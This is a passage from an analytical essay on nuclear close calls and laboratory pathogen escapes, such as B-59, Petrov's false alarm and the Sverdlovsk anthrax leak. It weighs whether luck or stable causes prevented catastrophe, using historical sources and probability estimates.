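The US Navy planned to signal submarines to surface by dropping four or five harmless explosive charges. The State Department sent this procedure to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the submarine captains later said it never reached them. On October 27, American ships dropped practice charges near the submarine B-59, which had been out of contact with Moscow for two days. Its crew did not know whether a war had started.

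The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team. The journalist Alexander Mozgovoi reported it in a Moscow newspaper in 1995 and later in a book, *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002). Orlov said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo and shouted, "We will die, but we will sink them all". Savitsky then controlled his anger and decided to surface after consulting the political officer and Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff.

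A more dramatic version spread after a conference in Havana in 2002. The director of the National Security Archive told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", as quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. In this version, the other two officers wanted to fire and only Arkhipov refused. Orlov described a consultation but did not mention a vote.

Arkhipov's only known public statement is a 1997 talk, translated as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. In his account, the danger came after B-59 surfaced that night. American planes flew 20 to 30 meters above it, dazzled the captain with searchlights and fired more than 300 shells. Arkhipov said that the captain could have believed war had begun and dived at once, but that within a couple of minutes it became clear the planes were firing past the submarine. He said nothing about his own part, and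 used the word "nuclear" only when referring to the headline of Mozgovoi's article.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, gave the historian Svetlana Savranskaya a fuller version in 2012. According to Ketov, Savitsky did call for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signaling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signaling, called the captain back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

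Orlov says the outburst happened underwater, before the decision to surface, while Ketov says it happened on the surface. Ketov was not on board, and the crew members who support his story did not witness the exchange on the tower. The submarine's communications officer told Savranskaya that the crew never came close to firing the torpedo intentionally, although there was some danger of an accident. Even so, Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that unreliable communications and broken equipment might have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once. The captain of another submarine, B-130, ordered his crew to ready torpedoes mainly because he feared the political officer would report him for hesitating.

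If the reports about B-59 are correct, Hellman thinks it is not unreasonable to put the chance that the crew would fire the torpedo at around 25%, since one of the two officers wanted to. Ketov's version suggests a lower figure, because the order still had to be passed down the stairs and the torpedo crew had to carry it out. Firing one torpedo at sea would also not have been a global catastrophe in itself. If there was a 25% chance of firing, and a 25% chance that firing would lead to all-out nuclear war, the chance of such a war from this incident was about 6%. The second 25% is a guess, since nobody knows how Kennedy would have responded to the loss of American ships.

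### The stray U-2 and the weapons in Cuba

On the same day, Captain Charles Maultsby was flying a U-2 spy plane near the North Pole to collect radioactive particles from Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights made it hard to navigate by the stars, and he entered Soviet airspace by mistake. Soviet fighters chased him for 300 miles before they had to refuel. Two American fighters, armed with nuclear missiles because of the crisis, took off from Alaska to escort him home. Their pilots had orders not to fire the missiles without the president's authority, but each was alone in the cockpit and physically able to do so. Maultsby ran out of fuel and glided out of Soviet airspace.

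A nuclear war could have started if the American pilots had met the Soviet fighters and fired a nuclear missile, or if Soviet commanders had mistaken the U-2 for the start of an attack. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that the plane could be "easily taken for a nuclear bomber". But the fighters never met, and the Soviet Union did not respond with an attack. The evidence for this incident is much better than for the one on B-59. The US Secretary of State mentioned it at a meeting that same morning, and Khrushchev wrote his letter within days.

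American leaders also did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. This became public only in 1992. Early in the crisis, most participants in Kennedy's discussions, including Kennedy, favored air strikes followed by an invasion. His staff prepared a version of his televised speech announcing that the strikes had taken place. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, later said that the invaders "almost surely would have been met by nuclear fire".

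McNamara may have been too certain. The Soviet commander of nuclear forces in Cuba later wrote that "Only madmen could unleash a war" with these weapons, as quoted in the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60*. On October 27 Moscow also repeated an order not to use them without its permission. It is well established that the weapons were in Cuba, but uncertain what officers under bombardment would have done with them. A catastrophe would have required an American invasion, a Soviet decision to use the weapons, and escalation beyond Cuba. Kennedy and Khrushchev prevented the invasion by reaching a deal.

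### The odds that participants gave

McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later put the risk of nuclear war in the crisis at up to 1 in 100. Kennedy's estimate, between one in three and even, was 33 to 50 times as high, although the two men had attended many of the same meetings. They may have been estimating different events. Greaves presents Kennedy's remark as about all-out nuclear war, but Hellman reports it as the odds of war, which would include a purely conventional war.

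Neither Kennedy, who died in 1963, nor Bundy, who published his figure in 1988, knew about the short-range weapons in Cuba when he gave his estimate, which could have made both estimates too low. They also knew little about what Soviet leaders were thinking, which could have led them to overestimate the danger. Their figures imply very different risks over several crises. Three crises with a one in three chance of war would produce at least one war 70% of the time, while three with a 1 in 100 chance would do so only 3% of the time.

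### False alarms, an exercise and a research rocket

On November 9, 1979, computers at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, appeared to show a Soviet nuclear attack. Someone had left an exercise tape in the system. Officers checked the warning against separate radars, which detected no missiles. The following June, a general called President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to say that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling Carter when the general called again to say that no other warning system had detected the missiles. A faulty computer chip had caused the false alarm.

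Either alarm could have caused a war only if the president had believed it and ordered a launch before the other sensors exposed the mistake. Government investigators examined the failures soon afterwards, so the technical causes are well documented. The account of Brzezinski's calls relies more on the memories of the people involved.

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the alarm was false. He doubted that the United States would begin a war with so few missiles, could not see them in the satellite images, and knew that the system was new and unreliable. Lewis and colleagues write that the rules required him to report an attack at once, and that Soviet leaders would then have had only eight to ten minutes to retaliate.

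Podvig considers a catastrophe in this case "extremely unlikely". The alarm had apparently already gone automatically to the General Staff, where false alarms arrived fairly regularly. If Soviet leaders had believed it, they would next have issued a preliminary command, which lets a launch order pass through the communication system but does not launch anything. They would then have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. No missiles were coming, so there would have been no explosions.

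Earlier Soviet false alarms support this reading. In January 1978, an officer showing a radar station to a senior Communist Party official ran a training program that simulated an attack from China. The alarm reached every higher command center, and the early-warning army canceled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. Nobody began the retaliation procedure. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centers an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed. However, Podvig assumes that Soviet leaders would have followed their plans at one of the tensest moments of the Cold War.

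Two months after Petrov's alarm, NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet intelligence had already told its officers to look for signs of a surprise attack, and feared that an exercise might disguise one. Soviet air forces in Eastern Europe went on higher alert. Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer secretly working for Britain, warned the West that the fear was real. But a general who served on the Soviet General Staff said there was never a "war scare" at its headquarters.

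For the exercise to cause a war, Soviet leaders would have had to conclude that an attack was imminent and then decide to strike first. There is no good evidence that they reached that conclusion, and the exercise ended on schedule. But the Soviet archives have released no records of how the top leadership reacted, so it remains possible that they did.

In January 1995, Norwegian scientists launched a large rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia a month earlier, but the message apparently never reached the radar operators, who detected what could have been a missile from a submarine. Lewis and colleagues describe President Boris Yeltsin holding one of Russia's nuclear briefcases while he discussed the rocket with a general by telephone. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase. Podvig doubts this because no disinterested source has confirmed it, and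 some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the briefcase to him only on the day after the launch. Even if he used it, the available accounts do not suggest that anyone issued the preliminary command, and the rocket was soon clearly heading away from Russia.

### Why the three main collections disagree

Lewis and colleagues examine 13 cases and conclude that the world "has, indeed, been lucky". They find that individuals prevented nuclear use on several occasions, often by disobeying the rules. But they deliberately chose cases that involved misunderstanding and human judgment and left out the 1961 Berlin crisis because they thought its escalation was strategic. The cases are therefore evidence that individual judgment can be important, but not of how often people in such positions judge well.

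Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, reviews dozens of alleged nuclear crises since 1945 and 12 technical incidents. He judges that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant", and that the people in charge of nuclear weapons were, with rare exceptions, careful and responsible.

Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents but do not score how close each came to war, because this depends on subtle historical judgments about which experts disagree, and they cite Chatham House and Tertrais as an example. The list covers much more than near-wars. It includes the Second World War, al-Qaeda's attempts to buy uranium, and an incident during the Cuban crisis in which a bear set off an intruder alarm and, because of a wiring or signaling mistake elsewhere, nuclear-armed aircraft headed toward a runway. Counting all 60 as equally close calls would greatly exaggerate the danger.

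People can accept the same facts about Petrov's alarm and reach opposite conclusions. Lewis and colleagues emphasize that one officer had to use his own judgment when the machines were wrong. Someone who shares Tertrais's view could reply that careful officers are part of the safety system, and that Petrov was on duty to make such judgments. It would help to know what most other officers would have done in his place. The case of the thirty missile command centers is some evidence that skepticism was common, though disobeying an order to go on alert is easier than dismissing a report of incoming missiles.

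In November 1962, two people reacted differently to the same false warning of a Soviet attack. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for Britain and the United States, had a telephone code to signal that an attack was imminent, and the signal came after his arrest. His British contact guessed that the Soviets had broken the code and did not report the signal. His American contact passed it to his superiors, who made further checks.

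How close an incident came to disaster also depends on how one measures closeness. Brzezinski was about to wake the president, but the false alarm could still have been discovered before a launch. In the U-2 incident, nuclear-armed pilots were in the air but never met an enemy. Someone who measures closeness in minutes will give the Brzezinski calls more weight than someone who estimates the probability of each remaining step.

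### Escapes from laboratories

The same questions apply to laboratory accidents, but the steps remaining before a catastrophe are biological. A germ has to escape, infect someone, spread faster than health officials can contain it, and kill a large proportion of the people it infects.

In 1977, an H1N1 influenza virus that had disappeared from humans twenty years earlier reappeared in China and the Soviet Union, then spread around the world. It was almost identical to strains from about 1950. Influenza mutates quickly, so the virus could hardly have circulated unnoticed for all that time. Most scientists think it came from a frozen sample, through either a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial that used live virus, but nobody has proved which.

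Nothing contained this outbreak. Estimates of the deaths run as high as about 700,000, but the disease was usually mild, and many people over about 25 had immunity from earlier infections. For these reasons, the virus did not cause a global catastrophe with many millions of deaths, even though it escaped and spread worldwide. A deadlier strain to which few people were immune could have caused one. Extinction was much less likely, for the same reasons that would protect survivors in any ordinary pandemic.

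In August 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox. She worked one floor above a laboratory where scientists studied the virus. The last natural case in the world had occurred in Somalia ten months earlier. Parker died, and her mother caught a mild case and recovered. Investigators in an official inquiry thought the virus had probably traveled through an air duct, but a court later cleared the university of breaking safety law, and the route remains uncertain.

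Health officials stopped the outbreak by tracing, isolating and vaccinating several hundred contacts. If smallpox had escaped these measures, it could have caused a local epidemic, but a worldwide one was unlikely because the world still had vaccine, experienced vaccination teams and many immune adults. The same accident would be more dangerous today because most people under 50 have never received the vaccine.

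In April 1979, a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible, and the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues later found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The city had more than a million people, and the wind had carried the spores away from its center. If the wind had blown in another direction, the spores might have killed many more. But anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so the accident was never close to a global catastrophe. It is better evidence that a secret weapons program could have a serious accident and hide the cause for thirteen years.

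### What is missing from the record

Governments often keep such incidents secret to protect military information or avoid embarrassment. Airlines, by contrast, learn from open investigations of accidents. Britain and the United States have released more information about their nuclear incidents than other nuclear powers have, so their incidents appear more often in the lists. Baum and colleagues expect that their collection covers American incidents relatively well. Very little is public about incidents in China or North Korea, so we can hardly tell whether they have had fewer. Podvig finds almost no documents about Soviet accidents, but he is fairly confident that memoirs and interviews have revealed the most serious ones.

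The political scientist Andrew Bennett argues that a better list could set a lower limit on nuclear risk, since the real number of close calls is presumably higher than the public number. This is reasonable for well-documented cases, but a list can also include incidents that were exaggerated or never happened. John Bordne, an American missile operator, said his unit on Okinawa received a mistaken order to launch 32 nuclear missiles during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Others have disputed his account, and Baum and colleagues accept that there may have been no such order.

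Political leaders can have reasons to exaggerate as well as to conceal. After India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire in 2025, President Trump said the United States had stopped a nuclear conflict. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Indian and Pakistani analysts found that neither country had made a nuclear threat or thought the other had. Accounts of the two countries' 1999 crisis over Kargil still conflict. Pakistan's prime minister said President Clinton had told him that Pakistan's army was moving nuclear warheads. The army's leader, Pervez Musharraf, later wrote that Pakistan's nuclear delivery system was not operational at the time.

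Later testimony can also make an incident look less serious. According to early reports, Prime Minister Golda Meir authorized the assembly of 13 nuclear weapons during the 1973 Arab–Israeli war. An account published forty years later says that her defense minister proposed preparing for a nuclear demonstration and that she refused.

Because disclosure is slow, recent decades can look safer than they were. The public first read about B-59 after 33 years and about the short-range weapons in Cuba after 30. An incident in 2000 that stayed secret for as long as B-59 would not become public until 2033. A shortage of known close calls since the Cold War is therefore weak evidence that they have become less common.

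## How much of past safety was luck

People who agree about what happened aboard B-59 or in Petrov's control center can still disagree about whether luck prevented nuclear war, often because they mean different things by "luck". Some mean that the escape was improbable, some that nobody planned it, and some that a sensible person happened to be in the right job.

### A test for luck

An investigator can test an incident for luck by imagining a change to a detail that nobody controlled and asking whether catastrophe would have followed. A different wind at Sverdlovsk might have led to many more deaths but could not have caused a global catastrophe. If Ketov's account is right, the captain's order on B-59 might have reached the torpedo crew had the stairway been clear, though a nuclear war would still have required several more steps.

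Luck in this sense comes in degrees. The degree depends on how many small and likely changes would have led to disaster, not on how frightened the participants were. Only changes that nobody chose count. If Kennedy had decided to invade Cuba, a nuclear war might well have followed, but that only shows that his decision was important.

Luck can lie in what nature permits, in how events turn out, or in who is in charge. The difficulty of building nuclear weapons was lucky only relative to what people knew at the time, and it is little guide to the next invention, which will depend on different physics. The stairway and the wind were luck in how events turned out. Such events could easily go the other way next time, so they matter more for estimating the risk of future incidents.

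Luck in who is in charge is harder to judge. Chatham House notes that Kennedy's military advisers continually pushed for a full invasion of Cuba. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, later said that if some of the able people in those discussions had been president, there would have been a nuclear war. He was not a neutral judge of his brother, but the presidency could easily have gone to someone else. Kennedy beat Richard Nixon in the 1960 popular vote by less than 0.2 percentage points, and nobody knows what Nixon would have done in his place.

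Having a careful person in charge isn't luck if the system reliably selects careful people. Elections, promotions and training do some of this, and cabinets and legislatures can restrain a reckless leader. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, points out that many leaders of the newer nuclear powers head personalist regimes, where institutions and public opinion constrain them less. Their overconfidence and other biases then have more influence on decisions, and safety depends more on who happens to be in charge.

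### The case for luck

Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State who advised Kennedy during the Cuban Missile Crisis, wrote in *Esquire* in 1969 that its outcome had been "plain dumb luck". He had wanted to bomb the missile sites at once, and he thought Kennedy had gambled by choosing a blockade, which gave the Soviets time to finish them. The New York Review of Books quotes his complaint, from a history by Elie Abel, that the Americans were "too eager to make an agreement with the Russians". His verdict is the most quoted on the crisis, often by people who want fewer nuclear weapons, though he was making nearly the opposite point. He did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons, which might have made his own plan the most dangerous. His verdict is therefore weak evidence that the world came close to war by accident.

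Other officials had less reason to belittle Kennedy's choices. In *What Luck Has to Do With It*, Kalanyos (2026) argues that luck has been essential in preventing nuclear war. Kalanyos lists several people who have acknowledged its role, including General George Lee Butler, the last commander of the US Strategic Air Command, and Robert McNamara, who had argued against the idea until later in life. McNamara's change of mind carries some weight because he had been present for the deliberations and had defended the administration's handling of the crisis.

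The political scientist Scott Sagan made a more systematic case in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Some theorists believed that well-run organizations could operate dangerous technology with almost no serious accidents. Others, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, believed that accidents were bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct a mistake. Sagan examined the history of US nuclear forces, which seemed likely to support the first view because no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion. He found many dangerous incidents that were not apparent from that record. Commanders wanted weapons to be ready as well as safe, and people had reasons to conceal their mistakes.

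Sagan also found that extra safeguards could create new dangers. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber flying near the radar base at Thule, Greenland, so that its crew could report whether the base still existed if communications failed. In 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off but did not cause a nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion could have destroyed the base and looked like the Soviet attack the flight was meant to detect. Even so, Kalanyos reports that Sagan did not want to overstate the part luck played in 1962, because many other factors had shaped the crisis.

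The French scholar Benoît Pelopidas has done the most to bring luck into the academic study of nuclear weapons. *The unbearable lightness of luck* (Pelopidas, 2017) argues that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear crises is dangerous. Pelopidas uses unpublished French sources to show how France came to interpret the Cuban crisis, and finds that some causes of this overconfidence were especially acute there. He also rejects the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution.

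*Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (Pelopidas, 2020) defines an escape from nuclear disaster as lucky, roughly, if it happened independently of the practices meant to control nuclear weapons, or because those practices failed. An officer who prevents a disaster by ignoring the rules would be an example. This definition counts more escapes as luck than the test of small changes does. If nine out of ten officers would have ignored the same rule, the outcome depended little on who was on duty, but it still counts as luck under this definition because the official procedure did nothing to produce it.

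Pelopidas accuses scholars of survivability bias. Because the world survived its crises, they assume the crises were under control. He is right that survival cannot show that the procedures worked, although it is evidence against a very high risk.

Kalanyos goes further and treats luck as something nobody can calculate, criticizing an earlier writer, Alan Phillips, for trying. This makes the case for luck harder to use, because nobody could then say that luck was likely to run out. The philosopher Matthew Rendall, whom Kalanyos cites with approval, argues that deterrence is certain to fail one day, though perhaps not in the short or medium term. That is true of any constant risk above zero, but how long it takes depends on the size of the risk. The probability of a war reaches one half after about 700 years if the risk is 0.1% a year, and after 69 years if it is 1%.

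### The case against

Participants in the Cuban crisis long gave a different account of it. In Time's *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, six of Kennedy's former officials, including McNamara, credited its resolution to the pressure of the blockade and to diplomacy that used every useful means of communication. They wrote this in 1982, ten years before they could have learned about the short-range weapons in Cuba. Their account explains how the two leaders reached a deal but doesn't cover what might have happened on a submarine or in a lost spy plane in the meantime.

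The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that very few political goals are worth a nuclear war, and that the consequences of one are so obvious that even aggressive leaders will back off long before it starts. In 1981 he argued that the spread of nuclear weapons might therefore do more good than harm, and he later suggested that an Iranian bomb could stabilize the Middle East. If he is right, small accidents rarely matter, because leaders on both sides are looking for a way to avoid war.

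Sagan and Waltz debated this question for years. Sagan's main reply was that leaders do not handle the weapons themselves. Even if a president is terrified of war, a military organization following its own routines may do something that could start one. Waltz's argument is more convincing for deliberate attacks than for accidents, because fear of war gives a leader a reason to doubt a false alarm but cannot prevent a bomber from crashing.

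Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, criticizes the long record of alarming predictions. As early as 1947, many people thought a third world war was almost inevitable. Later experts expected dozens of countries to get nuclear weapons, and some thought it nearly certain that terrorists would explode one in the United States. Gavin also compares recent fears about Iraq, Iran and North Korea with the case of China under Mao Zedong. Mao had fought American troops in Korea, attacked India, caused millions of deaths at home and talked of winning a nuclear war. Yet China built few nuclear weapons, never used one, and soon became an American partner.

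These failed predictions are all evidence against the forecasters, some stronger than others. The absence of a world war adds little because it is part of the same survival record. The slow spread of nuclear weapons is better evidence, because dozens of governments made separate decisions and most chose not to build a bomb.

Gavin concludes that nobody knows why there has been no thermonuclear war. He accepts that declassified documents show that Cold War crises were far more dangerous than scholars had thought, and that the crises over Berlin and Cuba would have been unlikely without nuclear weapons. He also doubts that the weapons were needed to keep the peace. The Soviet Union was exhausted after 1945, the United States did not want more territory, and conquest has since become less profitable for reasons largely unrelated to nuclear weapons. If the great powers had little reason to fight,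 deterrence and luck may both have contributed less to the long peace than people think.

Weiner argues in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence* (2023) that the safe endings of past nuclear incidents may have been coincidences. She is answering people who count each one as a success for the system, on the assumption that cooler heads and technical safeguards prevail whenever something goes wrong. Her examples include the Goldsboro bombs, which she thinks probably should have exploded, and Petrov's remark that "They were lucky it was me on shift that night." She believes that another officer would probably have reported an attack and started a nuclear war, but Podvig's account of Soviet procedures makes this doubtful. Goldsboro is a better example of luck, though an explosion there would mainly have harmed part of North Carolina.

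### What a run of safe endings implies

Suppose there have been 20 close calls, each with an independent 10% chance of ending in nuclear war. The probability of avoiding war in all of them was 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the world was lucky, though not astonishingly so. If each chance were 25%, the probability would have been 0.3%, and if each were 1%, it would have been 82%.

Nobody knows the risk of each close call, so it is more useful to work backward from the safe endings. After *k* safe endings and no disasters, Laplace's rule puts the risk at the next close call at

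1 / (*k* + 2)

With 20 safe endings, the estimated chance that a close call does not end safely is 1/22, or about 4.5%. Twenty close calls in 71 years is 0.28 a year, so the annual risk is 0.28 × 4.5%, or about 1.3%.

Hellman points out that at a risk of 1% a year, a child born today would more likely than not live to see a nuclear war, assuming a life of about 85 years. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 21/45 that the next 24 close calls, about 85 years' worth, will also end safely, so the risk over the child's lifetime is 53%. Compounding 1.3% a year over 85 years gives 67%, which is too high because the risk is unknown and should not be averaged before compounding.

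The 1.3% estimate is close to the 1.4% that Laplace's rule gives for 71 peaceful years without using close calls. The two figures don't confirm each other, because both result from the same absence of war, and the number of close calls almost cancels out in the 1.3% estimate.

| Close calls counted in 71 years | Risk at the next one | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 1.3% |
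| 60 | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 1.4% |

Someone who discovers 180 secret incidents should therefore think that close calls are more common but less dangerous, and their estimate of the annual risk should barely change. The estimate would change more if they had a separate reason to think each incident was dangerous. If historians studied the 20 known cases and put the risk of each at 2%, the chance of surviving all 20 would be 67%. If the 180 secret incidents were just as dangerous, the chance of surviving all 200 would be under 2%, so either the secret incidents were milder or the historians' 2% was too high.

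The starting assumption has a larger effect than the count. A common alternative to Laplace's rule, proposed by the statistician Harold Jeffreys, places more weight on risks near 0 and near 100%. It gives a risk of 2.4% at the next close call and an annual risk of about 0.7%.

Close calls also differ in severity, so a bear setting off an alarm should not count as much as a captain calling for a nuclear torpedo. If three of the 20 incidents each carried a 25% risk of nuclear war and the other 17 each carried 0.1%, the chance of getting through all 20 without nuclear war was about 41%, and nearly all the danger came from the three. In that case, a forecaster would do better to estimate how often such serious incidents occur than to count every technical fault.

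The incidents are not independent either. Several of the best-known ones happened during a few days in October 1962, when the same leaders were making decisions and the same forces were on alert. If 20 incidents amounted to five separate episodes, each with a 10% risk, the chance of surviving them all was 59%, compared with 12% for 20 independent incidents at the same risk. Incidents can also make each other worse, as a real accident during a false alarm would.

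Uncertainty about the risk links the incidents in another way. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that every close call carries a 1% risk or that every one carries a 19% risk. The average risk is still 10%, but the probability of 20 safe endings is about 42%, the average of 82% at the lower risk and 1.5% at the higher. After 20 safe endings, this person should be about 98% sure that the risk is 1%.

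### One strong cause or many separate escapes

This last calculation supports a good argument against the more dramatic accounts of the Cold War. If the world had faced a 25% chance of destruction on 20 separate occasions, its chance of surviving them all would have been 0.3%. A stable cause that reduced the risk to 0.5% each time would have made survival 90% likely. Unless there is strong evidence for the individual 25% estimates, or the stable cause is very implausible, it is more reasonable to conclude that most of the incidents were less dangerous than they looked.

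The argument is much weaker against someone who makes a moderate estimate. If each close call carried a 2% risk, the chance that all 20 would end safely was 67%, so the safe endings favor the stable cause by only about 1.4 to 1. But at that level of risk, the chance of nuclear war over the next 20 close calls would still be about one in three.

Stable causes of this kind seem to have existed. The Soviet practice of waiting for nuclear explosions before retaliating would have stopped every false alarm without anyone needing to be brave or lucky. American officers checked computer warnings against separate radars in 1979 and 1980. But neither practice would have prevented an accident on B-59. A cause can explain only the incidents it applies to, and no single check covers false alarms, lost planes, stray bombs and frightened captains. Fear of nuclear war comes closest to covering them all,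 since it gives almost everyone involved a reason to hesitate.

Layered checks also protect less than they seem to if they can fail together. Three checks that each miss one dangerous error in ten will together miss only one in 1,000 if their failures are independent. But if a shared fault, such as a general belief that war is imminent, disables all three in one case in 20, they will miss about one error in 20.

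Other industries have enough accidents to show how often checks fail. *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses in the field* cites research that found 50 to 100 near misses for every accident, while other surveys found 300, 600 or 3,000. If nuclear war resembled an industry with 100 near misses per accident, it would be no surprise for 20 near misses to all end safely. The essay still expects a catastrophe within 50 to 100 years, because it assumes roughly one near miss a year that could lead to a global catastrophe.

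One reader commenting on the essay estimated the risk of nuclear winter at anywhere from 0.21% to 63% a century, depending on the assumed number of near misses and the proportion that end in disaster. (The higher figure comes from adding the annual risks. Compounding them gives 47%.) Factories can work out their ratio of near misses to accidents by counting accidents, but there has been no accidental nuclear war to count. The comparison with factories is useful mainly for showing that a long list of near misses is compatible with a low risk.

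Even a strong cause of safety may exist partly by luck. A country might have careful commanders because of a reform that one minister happened to favor. The cause may also disappear. Leaders who remember a crisis eventually retire, and faster missiles can leave less time to wait for confirmation. So evidence that a stable cause kept the peace is reassuring about the future only if that cause is still in place.

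### Threats that leave something to chance

The economist Thomas Schelling showed that deterrence and luck can be parts of the same explanation for past safety. Once both superpowers could destroy each other, neither could convincingly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, because doing so would be suicidal. A government could instead make what Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance, by entering a confrontation that might get out of hand. As Weiner quotes him, "the final decision is not altogether under the threatener's control". Schelling compared this to rocking a boat that neither passenger wants to overturn.

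A threat of this kind works only because the confrontation carries a real risk of disaster. Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, identify accidents and problems of self-control among the sources of that risk. People who credit this form of deterrence with keeping the peace must therefore accept that the chance of nuclear war was above zero, at least in the confrontations that took place.

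Deterrence and luck can work together. Suppose 100 disputes could each have become a confrontation with a 5% risk of nuclear war. If governments had gone ahead with all 100, the chance of avoiding war would have been 0.6%. If fear of war had stopped 95 of the confrontations, the chance would have been 77%. Deterrence would have removed most of the risk, but the world would still have needed some luck in the other five.

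*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025) turns Schelling's idea into a mathematical model. A defender first chooses how large an army to have. A challenger then decides whether to try to take something the defender values, and the defender decides whether to fight. Neither side would deliberately start a nuclear war over it. But a conventional war continues until one side wins or an accident turns it nuclear, so longer wars carry more risk, and wars between evenly matched armies last longest.

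Let *p* be the defender's probability of winning a conventional war, *n* the rate at which accidents turn the war nuclear, and *α* a number that sets how quickly wars end by conventional means. The probability that a war ends in a nuclear exchange is

*n* / (*n* + *α* / (*p*(1 − *p*)))

Setting *n* and *α* equal simplifies the arithmetic but makes the danger very high. Under that assumption, an even match gives a probability of 20%. If the defender has a 90% chance of winning, the probability falls to about 8%, because the war usually ends sooner.

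Schram finds that the nuclear era should have fewer wars between nuclear powers, but that these wars might be more aggressive because each side wants to finish quickly. He uses this to explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 so decisively. A slow campaign would have left more time for Western intervention and for accidents. The explanation fits, but a government trying to stop a revolt from spreading would have had reason to act quickly even without nuclear weapons.

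The model also shows that more nuclear danger does not always strengthen deterrence, because it frightens the defender as well as the challenger. If the defender would rather give way than risk a nuclear war, the challenger can go ahead, so the defender may need a larger army to make its promise to fight believable. This is one reason the United States still needed large conventional forces in Europe despite having nuclear weapons.

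These results depend on the assumption that short wars are safer. Schram says future research should consider cases in which a larger first strike or faster decisions raise the risk of escalation. That could easily happen if, for example, a sudden conventional attack looked like an attempt to destroy the other side's nuclear forces. The model also lets only the defender build up its army. It shows how a risk of accidents could keep the peace, but it cannot be used to estimate how large that risk has been, because the user has to supply *n*.

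### Whether lucky escapes made leaders more careful

Each close call could also change the risk at later ones. Kalanyos, a master's student at Carleton University, examined whether leaders who have experienced nuclear luck become more cautious. The study covers Petrov's false alarm and the Able Archer exercise, both in the autumn of 1983, and what American and Soviet leaders did afterwards.

President Ronald Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" earlier that year. Days after Able Archer ended, his national security adviser showed him reports of Soviet nuclear activity during the exercise. Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were afraid of an attack and that he wanted to reassure them. He set up a channel for direct contact with them outside the normal bureaucracy and became more open to arms control. But the CIA judged in December 1983, and again the following May, that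 Soviet leaders did not really fear an imminent war. In 1990, a presidential advisory board criticized the agency for dismissing the possibility too quickly.

The Soviet response was mixed. The government agreed to Reagan's proposal for the hotline between the two capitals, and some sources say the war scare led the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, to introduce the nuclear briefcase. But in June 1984 part of the Soviet nuclear force in Eastern Europe was reportedly still on quick alert. That November the military began testing Perimeter, a system that would let a few officers in an underground bunker order retaliation if their leaders were dead. Kalanyos suggests Soviet leaders took more risks because they believed they were losing the Cold War.

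The study is weak evidence that luck itself made anyone careful. The public did not learn about Petrov until the 1990s, so the Americans can only have been reacting to Able Archer. Reagan's diary shows that he had come to believe the Soviets were frightened, which would have been a good reason for caution even if nobody had been lucky. He had also watched a television film about nuclear war in October, before the exercise, and found it deeply depressing. Andropov died in February 1984, so the later Soviet measures came under a different leader. Kalanyos acknowledges that nobody can know everything that influenced these decisions, and that the Soviet side is especially hard to study because the archives are closed.

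If leaders do learn from close calls, the risk falls with each one. Suppose it began at 10% and fell by a tenth after each close call. The chance of surviving 20 would be about 40%, and the risk at the next one would be only 1.2%. Pelopidas worries that survival instead breeds overconfidence, which would raise the risk. If it began at 1% and rose by a tenth each time, the chance of surviving 20 would be about 56%, but the risk at the next one would be 6.7%. Surviving 20 close calls therefore hardly favors either possibility, although the next one would be more than five times as dangerous if the risk had been rising.

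## Building an estimate from chains of events

Because past close calls leave the level of danger so uncertain, some researchers estimate it by working out, step by step, how a disaster would happen. Engineers call this method probabilistic risk assessment and use it for nuclear reactors, spacecraft and the disposal of chemical weapons.

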